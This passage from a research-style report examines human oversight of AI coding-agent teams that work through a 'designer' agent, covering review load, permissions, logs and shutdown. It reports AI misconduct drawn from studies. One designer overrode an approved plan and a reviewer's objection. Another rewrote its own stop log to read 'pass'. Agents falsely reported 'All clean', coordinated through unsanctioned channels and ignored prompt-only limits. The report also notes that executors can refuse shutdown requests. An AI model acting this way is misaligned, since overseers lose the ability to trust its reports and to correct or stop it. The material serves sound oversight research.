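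The interviews suggest why people didn't feel more in control. Without ParallelPilot, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they returned to it, which was tiring but kept them familiar with the work. With ParallelPilot, one participant described "giving up my internal representation", and another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. Nine people saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier with the ordinary setup.

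The experiment left out much of the work that limits supervision in practice. Nobody had to review or merge code, and 20 minutes is too short to forget much about a session. In terms of the formula, ParallelPilot reduced the time needed to choose an agent and catch up with it. The study doesn't show how many agents a person can supervise while also checking their code.

### Twice as many pull requests at one company

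In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company that had to review and merge everything. In June 2025, its technology chief set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI accounted for only part of this. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

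The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled (3.1 times), partly because more developers were contributing. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
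| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have reached a limit. Extra work got a quick approval, an automated review or no human review. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

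He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The change in the table is small compared with the growth in volume, but the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. They didn't record how many agents each developer ran at once, or whether any developers worked through a designer agent, so the study measures pressure on reviewers, not fan-out.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests to open-source projects on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. When people took part, they were often giving an agent instructions rather than judging the change independently. A count of human comments can therefore make oversight look stronger than it is.

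*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, including pull requests by "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents. The share of fleet operators' pull requests reviewed by another person fell below 30%, while the share for pull requests without signs of AI use stayed near 80%. However, only about 50% of fleet operators' pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before the data showed detectable signs of AI, so agents can't explain the whole gap.

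### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. If lighter review had let through many changes that obviously broke the product, developers would probably have had to undo more of them. The decline is reasonable evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse.

Revert rates are much weaker evidence of whether reviewers still catch faults. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of adding a correction. If the to-do application had the wrong rule for late tasks, for example, the maintainer would probably correct the rule without removing the whole feature. As an invented example, suppose 4% of changes are faulty and developers revert half of those, giving a revert rate of 2%. If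 the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but developers revert only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2%.

He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the company multiplied each developer's bug fixes by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8, but they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but they couldn't check whether the fixes involved the same files.

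A flat revert rate doesn't show that human review was useless either. The AI reviewers may have caught some of the faults that people would otherwise have found. Human reviews may also have mattered most for things a revert rate doesn't measure, such as keeping the code easy to maintain and making sure more than one person understood it.

### More code, but few extra releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish.

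| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review changes and prepare releases. Their model fits the figures best when generated code is a poor substitute for that human effort. This is the same idea as Amdahl's law.

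The pattern fits a shortage of attention, but the study didn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing. Releases are also a rough measure of finished software, because a team that releases once a month may put twice as many features into each release. And review can't be the only obstacle. In four app marketplaces, developers published more new applications, which had already passed whatever review their developers gave them, but total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise.

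### Does a designer raise the limit?

A designer can take over more of the supervision than a dashboard can, because it also assigns the work and answers many of the questions. Suppose the 10 minutes of attention in the first example consist of two minutes to find the agent that needs help, three to recall its task, one to give an instruction and four to check the code. If the designer takes over everything except checking the code, each agent needs four minutes and the estimate rises from five agents to 11. If the person spends one minute reading the designer's summary of each piece of work instead of checking the code, the estimate rises to 41.

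The formula counts both increases equally, but the first comes from work that the person no longer has to do, while the second comes from the person reviewing a summary instead of the code. In the second case, a fault that the designer missed will probably reach the main branch. Reviewing agents can find some of these faults, but even the best agents still miss many.

*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) is one practitioner's account of his own business, not a study. Groth is the only person at Cindori, which makes Mac applications. He used to run several agents himself, copying information from one to another, and was often the only connection between them. He quotes another developer who has up to ten agents running on most days, switches between their conversations, and finishes with a "fried" brain.

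Groth now has one designer for each product or area of work. Each designer writes no code and brings him the questions and decisions from its executors in a single conversation. Another agent coordinates the designers and sends him a morning summary of what needs his attention. He tried a simpler version in Codex for about a month, but often had to go into the executors' sessions himself. The approach worked much better after he moved to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. He credits the model, though he switched coding tools at the same time. If he is right, the number of agents a person can supervise through a designer depends partly on how good the designer is.

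One of Groth's applications, Backdrop, had 363 commits from January to early September 2026, and then 2,028 in about two weeks. The commit counts exaggerate the change, because he used to work for a day or more before making one. A second application, Sensei, had 662 pull requests merged in five days. Reviewing them at 10 minutes each would have taken 22 hours a day, and even at two minutes each it would have taken more than four. Groth can't have checked all of this in the way the first example assumes, and fresh agents do much of the reviewing in his system. He still describes himself as the bottleneck, and he reports no figures on faults.

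His account shows that one person can direct far more work through a designer than by switching between agents, but not whether he catches as many mistakes. The maintainer of the to-do application could use a designer without checking less by still spending four minutes checking each piece and treating 11 executors as the upper limit. In practice, the number should be lower to leave some slack, and the designer should hold off on new pieces when finished ones begin to queue.

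## What can a person see and stop when a designer stands in between?

A person who works through a designer mostly sees what the designer passes on. In the example of 12 calendar connections, the maintainer of the to-do application might read one plan, a few questions and one summary, while the executors write thousands of lines of code and their own notes. How much the maintainer can correct depends on where they can step in and what they know at that moment.

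### Seven places to step in

| Point | What reaches the person | What the designer has already filtered | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Their own request, sometimes expanded by the designer | Nothing yet, though it will fill any gaps | Rewrite it |
| Plan | The pieces, their order and the shared decisions | Options it rejected, and decisions it didn't notice making | Change it before any code exists |
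| Permissions | A command or a request for access | Often the reason the executor needs it | Allow or refuse |
| Questions | A few grouped questions with options | Every question it answered itself | Decide |
| Merge | The changed code, test results and a summary | Doubts in the handoffs, failed attempts | Reject or ask for changes |
| Release | The running program | Any weakness it knows about but left out of its summary | Delay the release |
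| Shutdown | A list of agents and what they are doing | Little, if the harness supplies the list | Stop one executor or the whole team |

Systems differ in how much they let a person see and stop. Cursor's browser project needed no intervention once it was running, according to Lin, so people influenced it mainly through the instructions they wrote for each run. In Claude Code's agent teams, a person can open any executor's transcript, send it a message or stop it without going through the designer. An executor can also work in a mode that requires it to submit a plan before editing anything, but Anthropic says Claude Code approves that plan automatically, without review by the designer or the person. The executor's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts.

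Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. When code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is riskier in a team of agents, where executors may have written the tests from the designer's interpretation of the request.

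Some faults are also hard to see in a running program. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), trying out changes in a test environment worked well for behaviour the operator could see. The clearest failures were in backups, monitoring, audits and automatic recovery, where the operator could rely only on evidence produced by software.

### One mistaken instruction, many executors

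As the example of the late-task rule showed, a designer's mistake about a shared decision reaches every executor that relies on it, and none of them has a reason to question it.

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) describe a case where this happened despite several checkpoints. They studied their own workflow for Claude Code, in which the user approves a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list in turn. The designer then sends each executor one task and a list of the files it may change. They examined the logs of nine features in seven projects, including books and research papers as well as software. The executors nearly always worked one at a time.

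In one book project, the designer asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The authors replied with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The designer took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the list the authors had already approved. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The designer edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes, without asking. The authors found out afterwards and ordered the designer to undo the replacement.

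The person had a chance to prevent this at the question, the task list and the review, but the designer interpreted the answer, changed the approved list and decided what to do about the objection.

### How a doubt gets lost

An executor's doubt reaches the maintainer only if the executor mentions it in its handoff, the designer includes it in its summary, and the maintainer notices it there. If, for illustration, 80% of doubts get through each step, only about half ($0.8^3 \approx 51\%$) reach the maintainer's attention. Abdo and Brom give an example of the last step failing. In four separate tasks, an executor noted that the text of a chapter never referred to two of its figures. The designer copied each note into the log, but nobody acted on any of them until Abdo and Brom read the chapter themselves.

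The designer can also overrule a doubt that reaches it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a security exercise in which the lead agent isolated the wrong machine. Another agent had evidence pointing to a different machine and asked the lead to isolate that one, but the lead refused. The second agent's final report named the right machine in its text and the wrong one in the field that recorded which machine the team had isolated. A person who read only that field would not have seen the disagreement.

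Sometimes the designer passes on a report faithfully, but the report is wrong. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent cut a style checker's output down to one line with the number of files checked and a note that no fixes had been applied. The agent then reported "All clean," but the line showed only that the checker had run, not whether it had found errors. In another case, a test with a stand-in for the real client finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

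The paper recommends that an agent claiming success state which version it means, how it checked that version, which record supports the claim and what remains unchecked. For the to-do application, "the calendar export works" would become "version 14 of the export passed nine tests with weekly tasks, and nobody has opened the file in a real calendar program". The designer can shorten this for its summary but should keep the part about what remains unchecked.

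### Approvals without reading

For a long time, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

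Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a model that checks each risky action and can block it. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic published these results in support of its own feature as it made that feature the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The classifier also did worse on subtler cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission, much as the designer that replaced the figures did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes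 changes to live systems themselves.

A team makes the problem worse because every executor's permission requests go to the same maintainer. If 12 executors each make five requests an hour, the maintainer gets one a minute. Anthropic's manual suggests approving common operations in advance, which reduces the interruptions but lets the executors do more without asking.

An approval recorded under a person's name may have come from an agent. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Manji of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change. In 71 of 263 merges, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. Giving agents their own accounts would at least show which approvals were theirs.

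Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that rubber-stamping satisfies any oversight that checks only whether somebody approved. He proposes testing whether a second reader can use the record to predict what the agent would do if the situation changed slightly. For example, the record "counts from the due date, because the maintainer chose this for fixed weekly chores" would let a reader predict how the agent would handle a task finished three days late, while "date logic approved" would not.

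### Permissions that spread

An executor working on the calendar connections needs to edit a few files and run tests. The designer may also have permission to open pull requests or read the live database. If every executor inherits the designer's permissions, any of them can do as much damage by mistake as the designer could.

Claude Code's teams have this problem to some degree. Executors nearly always start with the designer's permission mode, which determines what they can do without asking, and nobody can choose a different mode for an individual executor when it starts. If the designer runs with all permission checks off, so do the executors. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with the checks off. A person can still change an executor's mode later, or define a role in advance with a shorter list of tools.

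*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a rule that the harness enforces each time one agent passes permissions to another. If $G_p$ is what the designer holds and $G_c$ is what it gives an executor, the rule includes the conditions

$$\operatorname{operations}(G_c) \subseteq \operatorname{operations}(G_p), \qquad \operatorname{depth}(G_c) < \operatorname{depth}(G_p).$$

The first condition means that the executor can't receive permission for an operation unless the designer has that permission too. Similar conditions cover the purpose of the work, the kinds of data and the places an agent may send results. Depth limits how many more times an agent can pass permissions on, so the chain must eventually end. In the paper's example, a designer that is allowed to summarise a confidential contract starts an executor to format the summary. If the designer tries to let that executor send data to an outside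 web address, the harness blocks it.

The rule stops permissions from growing but doesn't make them as narrow as they could be. A designer could still give every executor all its own permissions except one level of depth. Someone has to decide which permissions each piece of work needs, preferably when approving the plan.

Delegation can also make an action look authorised when it isn't. Anthropic explains that in a subagent's session, the designer's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the designer's own idea looks like a user request. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before the subagent starts and can refuse it. It checks the subagent's actions again when the results come back, but then it only attaches a warning for the designer.

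### Messages the designer doesn't see

Direct messages between executors help them react to each other's work, but the designer and the person may never learn what they agreed. Suppose the executors working on two calendar connections agree to skip tasks without a due date. If neither mentions this in its handoff, the designer has no reason to check whether the other ten connections do the same.

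Agents may also communicate in ways that nobody planned. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated through an unsanctioned channel, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Requiring executors to report to the designer is therefore not enough. The harness also has to limit what agents can reach and record what they do there.

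Claude Code labels messages between agents so that the receiver can tell they don't come from the user, and an executor can't approve a permission request on the user's behalf. In auto mode, the classifier reads each message before delivery and can block it. These measures apply only to messages sent through the official channel. Anthropic's manual indicates that Claude Code deletes the agents' mailbox folder when the session ends, so anyone checking the messages later would need another record, such as the transcripts.

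### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it helps against | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions for each executor | Damage outside the assignment | Setting them up, and stops when they are too narrow |
| Logs that link each change to its assignment | Errors that nobody can trace | Little while the team runs, more when someone reads them |
| Human approval of the plan and irreversible steps | A mistake that reaches every executor or can't be undone | Executors wait for an answer |
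| Spot checks of raw work | Doubts and faults missing from the summary | A few minutes per piece |
| A stop that reaches every agent | Work that continues after someone has found a problem | Nothing until someone uses it, then unfinished work |

**Permissions and limits.** In Abdo and Brom's workflow, nearly all the limits were instructions. After each group of tasks, the designer compared the project's files with a list made at the start of the round and was supposed to stop if anything had changed outside the assignments. The executors mostly kept to their files, and the check caught the one undeclared change that an executor left in the project folder. The designer followed its instructions less reliably. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped because of them only four times. Once it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The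 script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the designer carried on.

Three of the four stops were false alarms caused by a cloud file-syncing program. A stricter check would have halted the work more often for the same reason, unless someone had listed that program as a known source of changes. Abdo and Brom suggest letting ordinary software run the check and enforce the stop, though they haven't tested this. They cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which agents ignored limits that appeared only in their prompt, including one loop that ran 67 times despite a limit of 30.

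If a wrong date appears in a calendar, the logs should let the maintainer trace the faulty line to a commit, the commit to an executor's assignment, and the assignment to the request or answer behind it. The maintainer can then tell whether the executor departed from its instructions or the designer gave it the wrong ones. Cursor's staff could replay a session from its logs, but nobody could read all of them, so they had agents search the logs for patterns.

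It matters who writes the log. Abdo and Brom's designer kept the record of its own checks, and they can't recompute those checks because the workflow saved file lists only once per round. Sarkar's grite, the shared task record described earlier, is harder to alter unnoticed. It adds entries without overwriting old ones, and it calculates each entry's identifier from its contents, so an entry that is changed later no longer matches its identifier. Sarkar points out that such a log can reveal events that pull requests don't record, such as an agent repeatedly being refused a task because others have claimed it. He has demonstrated this only with simple scripts, not real agents.

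**Human approval.** None of the 12 executors can start until the plan is approved, so a ten-minute wait delays them all. That delay is still small compared with the work of redoing 12 connections. The rejection rates at Anthropic also suggest that people read plans more critically than individual commands, although they may have more reason to disagree with a plan. It makes sense for the person to focus on plans and irreversible steps, and to leave routine commands to the harness or a classifier.

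**Spot checks.** Suppose the designer's summary leaves out an important doubt about three of the 12 connections. If the maintainer picks three connections at random and compares the handoffs with the summary, the chance of finding at least one omission is

$$1-\binom{9}{3}\bigg/\binom{12}{3} \approx 62\%.$$

Checking three of the 12 pieces at four minutes each takes 12 minutes, compared with 48 for all of them. The maintainer should choose the pieces and open the executors' work directly, because the designer can influence even a check that is meant to be independent. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the reviewing agent was supposed to receive only the location and type of a document. In 39 of 81 recorded requests, the designer added its own text, such as a claim that it had already fixed earlier problems.

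**Stopping.** When a person asks the designer in a Claude Code team to shut down an executor, the designer sends a request, which the executor can refuse with an explanation. The person can also stop an executor directly from the list of agents. Shutdown may be slow because an executor first finishes its current request or command. Some executors run in separate terminal windows, which can stay open after the session ends. If the designer messages certain executors that are no longer running, Claude Code restarts them.

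Telling the designer to finish is therefore not a reliable way to stop the team. The harness should end every agent's process, cancel any jobs the agents started on other machines, withdraw their permissions and block restarts until a person allows them. It should keep the worktrees so that someone can examine the unfinished work. This is easiest when one organisation runs the whole team, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls singular governance. When several organisations share a system, no single organisation can reach every agent.

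### One accountable place, or one place for everything to go wrong?

The argument for a designer is that a person needs to correct only one agent. If the maintainer changes the date rule, the designer can update all 12 assignments. Without a designer, the maintainer would have to tell each executor separately and find out which of them had already used the old rule. The maintainer can also look in the designer's plan and log for the reason behind a decision.

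Cursor's early designs and the experiments with overlapping tasks support part of this, since agents did badly in both when none was responsible for the whole job. But this evidence is about coordination and doesn't measure whether a person finds more mistakes when working through a designer, so the claim that a designer makes oversight easier still rests mostly on argument.

The opposing argument is that the designer's errors affect everyone and that the designer controls the information a person would need to find them. The replaced figures and the wrongly isolated machine show that this can happen, but not how often, and Abdo and Brom didn't compare their workflow with one that had no designer. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that a designer shouldn't judge its own compliance. Relying on one agent can also cause delays, as Cursor's integrator did.

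Concentrated errors do have the advantage that checking a single connection can reveal them. Suppose each of 12 executors interprets the request itself and has an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding the date rule. The chance that at least one connection is wrong is $1-0.95^{12}$, or about 46%, but a check of one random connection has only a 5% chance of hitting a faulty one. If the designer instead interprets the rule for everyone, with the same 5% chance of misunderstanding it, the average number of faulty connections is still 0.6, but they are either all right or all wrong. The maintainer could then discover the mistake by checking any one of them against the original request. Comparing the connections with each other or with the designer's plan wouldn't reveal it, because they would all follow the same wrong rule.
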